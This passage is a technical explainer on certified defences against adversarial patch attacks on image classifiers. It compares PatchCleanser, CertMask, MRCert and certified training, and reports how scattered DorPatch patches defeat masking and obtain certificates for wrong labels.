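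The defence therefore can't return a wrong label. If the first round is unanimous, the agreed label is the one predicted under M, which is correct. If a wrong label reaches the second round, adding M produces the correct label, so the predictions disagree and the defence rejects the wrong label. If the most common label is wrong, M is among the masks that disagree with it, and the correct label predicted under M passes the second round.

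Using a vision transformer on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 59.0% of test images against any square patch covering 3% of the image, with 83.8% accuracy on clean images. In a separate test on 1,000 ImageNet images, the defence classified 77.2% correctly under an attack with 100 steps and one patch position, and 69.9% under an attack with 200 steps and ten positions. Its certified accuracy on these images was 63.6%, which means no single patch of the size covered could lower its accuracy below that.

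### Masking two or three patches

The proof relies on a single mask that hides everything the attacker changed. If the attacker uses two patches too far apart for one mask, or one patch larger than the defender planned for, such a mask may not exist. The guarantee therefore has to include the number of patches and their maximum size.

To cover K patches, the defender replaces each mask with a combination of K masks. The certificate then requires a correct prediction under every combination of 2K masks. He and colleagues calculated how many times the classifier has to run on one image when there are 36 mask positions.

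| Patches covered | Runs for one round | Runs for two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36 | 630 |
| Two | 630 | 1.98 × 10⁵ |
| Three | 7,140 | 2.55 × 10⁷ |

There are 630 ways to choose two of the 36 positions and 7,140 ways to choose three. The second round pairs up these choices. Xiang and colleagues measured 16.7 milliseconds for one run of their transformer on a single graphics card. At that speed, the two rounds would take about 55 minutes per image for two patches and nearly five days for three.

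Many of these runs are duplicates, because different pairs of combinations can cover the same positions. Masks at positions 1 and 2 followed by masks at 3 and 4 give the same image as masks at 1 and 3 followed by masks at 2 and 4. Without the duplicates, a certificate takes about 67,000 runs (19 minutes) for two patches and 2.4 million runs (11 hours) for three. Processing images in batches would reduce the time further. Classifying an ordinary clean image takes much less time, since the defence usually stops after the first round.

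More masks also hide more of the object. Xiang and colleagues kept the total patch area fixed by comparing two 1% patches with one 2% patch on 500 images from each dataset. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Certified accuracy in the tests by Xiang and colleagues | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 2% square | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two 1% squares | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |

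Splitting the budget lowered certified accuracy by 6 to 17 points. A certificate fails whenever any combination of masks causes an error on the clean image, so an image without a certificate may still withstand every attack. The drop therefore doesn't mean that two patches fooled the classifier more often.

To help their classifiers cope with the masks, Xiang and colleagues trained them on images with two blank 128 × 128 squares at random positions. Against one 2.4% patch on CIFAR10, this raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 39.4% to 78.8% and the transformer's from 77.5% to 89.1%. On ImageNet, with a 2% patch, the transformer improved by less than three percentage points.

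However, training on blank squares doesn't prepare a classifier for adversarial content. In He and colleagues' tests, a single 3% patch defeated ResNets that had been trained this way.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the computation in *CertMask* by using only one round of masking. Their masks cover every possible patch position at least k times, where k is unrelated to the number of patches. The method assumes a single rectangular patch of known size, so it gives no guarantee against two patches that no mask can hide together.

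They report 75.5% certified accuracy for a 2% patch on ImageNet, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. But their formula gives 1,176 masks for this setting, more than the 630 mask pairs that PatchCleanser needs with 36 masks. Their four theorems also concern only the number of masks needed to cover a patch.

When the predictions disagree, the final step of CertMask returns a class that appears exactly k times. In principle, an attacker could also make a wrong class appear k times, and the theorems do not rule this out.

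### DorPatch against masking

PatchCleanser's masks often work against attacks that its proof does not cover. He and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a 3% patch budget and masks chosen for patches of up to 3%. The table also gives the share of patched images for which the defence returned a wrong label that passed the certification test.

| Attack in the tests by He and colleagues | Robust accuracy, no defence | Robust accuracy, PatchCleanser | Wrong label with a certificate |
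|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, one patch, fixed position | 6.2% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| LOAP, one patch, moving | 4.7% | 89.5% | 0.0% |
| RP2, scattered stickers | 0.0% | 56.4% | 0.8% |
| DorPatch, scattered and built to survive masking | 4.4% | 10.2% | 49.8% |

RP2 was the strongest attack on the undefended network, but the defence's masking recovered more than half of the images. A single LaVAN patch also did little damage when its budget rose to 12%, four times larger than planned. The defence still classified 76.2% of images correctly, probably because a 69 × 69 mask hides most of such a patch.

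DorPatch defeats PatchCleanser mainly because its optimisation includes blanked copies. Without them, robust accuracy rose from 10.2% to 86.7%, about the same as against a single patch. Removing the term that spreads the pieces evenly only lowered robust accuracy from 10.2% to 9.0%. Scattering therefore achieved little by itself in this test, and the attacker also had to prepare for masking.

He and colleagues also tried pairs of masks, but only for the first round because of the computation required. Robust accuracy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%, but with a 6% budget it was only 3.1%. A second round might have recovered more images, but pairs of masks can't hide a patch with many separate pieces.

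At a 3% budget, DorPatch can change up to 30 groups of 7 × 7 pixels, which may all be separate from each other. A certificate for 30 patches would require the model to answer correctly under any 60 masks, including sets that hide the entire image, since there are only 36 mask positions.

The defender could instead use masks that exactly fit the groups. Thirty such masks would hide only 3% of the image, but there are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 of the 1,024 groups. Large masks hide too much of the image and small masks produce too many combinations, so a faster computer alone would not solve the problem.

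### Certificates for wrong labels

Nearly half of the DorPatch images in this test received a certificate for a wrong label. With larger patches, the share rose to 80.9% at a 6% budget and 87.1% at 12%. This seems to contradict the theorem that the defence never returns a wrong label on a certified image.

The theorem concerns a clean image whose correct label is known. Xiang and colleagues certify labelled test images to estimate how well the defence will work, and state that they don't aim to guarantee the answer for individual images in use. A user who receives a new image doesn't know its correct label and can only check whether all the two-mask predictions agree.

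DorPatch makes the predictions on the masked images agree on the wrong label. The check then correctly shows that adding one more patch of the stated size could not change the label, but the label is still wrong. The theorem also assumes that one mask can hide everything the attacker changed, which is not true for DorPatch.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that a single patch can't cause a wrong label to be certified if the clean image passes the check. Hiding the patch restores the clean image's label, so if the patch had changed the unmasked prediction, the two labels would differ and the patched image would fail the check. The results for LaVAN and LOAP fit this proof, as no wrong labels were certified.

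PatchCleanser can recover the correct label of a patched image but can't certify it. Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert to do both. A certificate for an image that already holds one patch has to allow for another, because the clean image and the images it must be compared with can differ by two patches. MRCert therefore uses up to four masks at once. On ImageNet images with 16 × 16 pixel patches, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.1%.

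MRCert still assumes that the attacker used at most one square patch. If its checks suggest two or more patches, it tries to recover the correct label but issues no certificate. A scattered patch could evade these checks too. If the classifier gives the same wrong label under every combination of three masks, the image passes as clean and receives a certificate.

### Certified training across shapes and scattered pixels

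Chiang and colleagues build the proof into training. For a patch at a given position, each pixel inside it can take any value from 0 to 1, and the pixels outside it are fixed. They pass these ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b + 3, and a and b each lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between 2 and 5. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, the prediction is certified for that position.

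Training then raises the worst-case margin over all positions. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 positions on a CIFAR10 image. Training a small network on all of them took 45.8 hours and gave a certified accuracy of 22.0%. Training on ten random positions per image took 0.8 hours and reached 18.6%. With the time saved, Chiang and colleagues could train a larger network, which reached 30.3%. Training that network on every position would have taken almost 15 days.

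Two 5 × 5 patches can be placed in about 307,000 pairs of positions. If the computation grew in proportion, training the small network on all pairs would take about two years on one graphics card. Random sampling would make training feasible, but certifying each test image would still require checking every pair.

Chiang and colleagues also tested whether training on squares helps against other shapes. They took their largest networks, which had been trained on 5 × 5 squares, and computed new certificates for other 25-pixel shapes.

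| Certified accuracy after training on squares | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

On CIFAR10 the protection carried over almost completely, even to lines that don't fit inside the training square. On MNIST it roughly halved for lines. Some of the rectangles had slightly more than 25 pixels, which explains part of the drop in protection against them.

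Here the network's resistance carries over from training to the new shapes, but the square's certificate does not, so Chiang and colleagues had to check every position of each new shape. Each shape was a single connected piece, but they could have checked two separate pieces in the same way.

PatchCleanser handles other patch shapes by adding masks. Xiang and colleagues chose six mask shapes that together cover any rectangle of up to 1% of the image. On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for squares to 49.8% for all such rectangles.

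For scattered pixels, Chiang and colleagues used a different bound. If an attacker can change any k pixels, the output of a first-layer unit can move by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights. With weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 and k = 2, the limit is 0.9. This one calculation covers every arrangement of k pixels, including all ways of dividing them among several patches.

These networks were trained specifically for scattered pixels, so their results are not evidence that training on squares carries over to scattered pixels. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 90.8% against any four pixels, close to the 91.5% against a 2 × 2 square. On CIFAR10, it was 31.2% against four pixels and 25.6% against ten. Ten pixels can cover any two 2 × 2 patches, but accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images was only 37.0%.

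Chiang and colleagues compared their method with randomised ablation, an earlier certified defence against scattered pixels that used a larger network. Randomised ablation certified 45.0% of CIFAR10 images against ten altered pixels, with a clean accuracy of 78.3%. Ten pixels are about 1% of a CIFAR10 image, a sixth of the budget DorPatch used to defeat the rectangle-trained ResNet-110 on most images.
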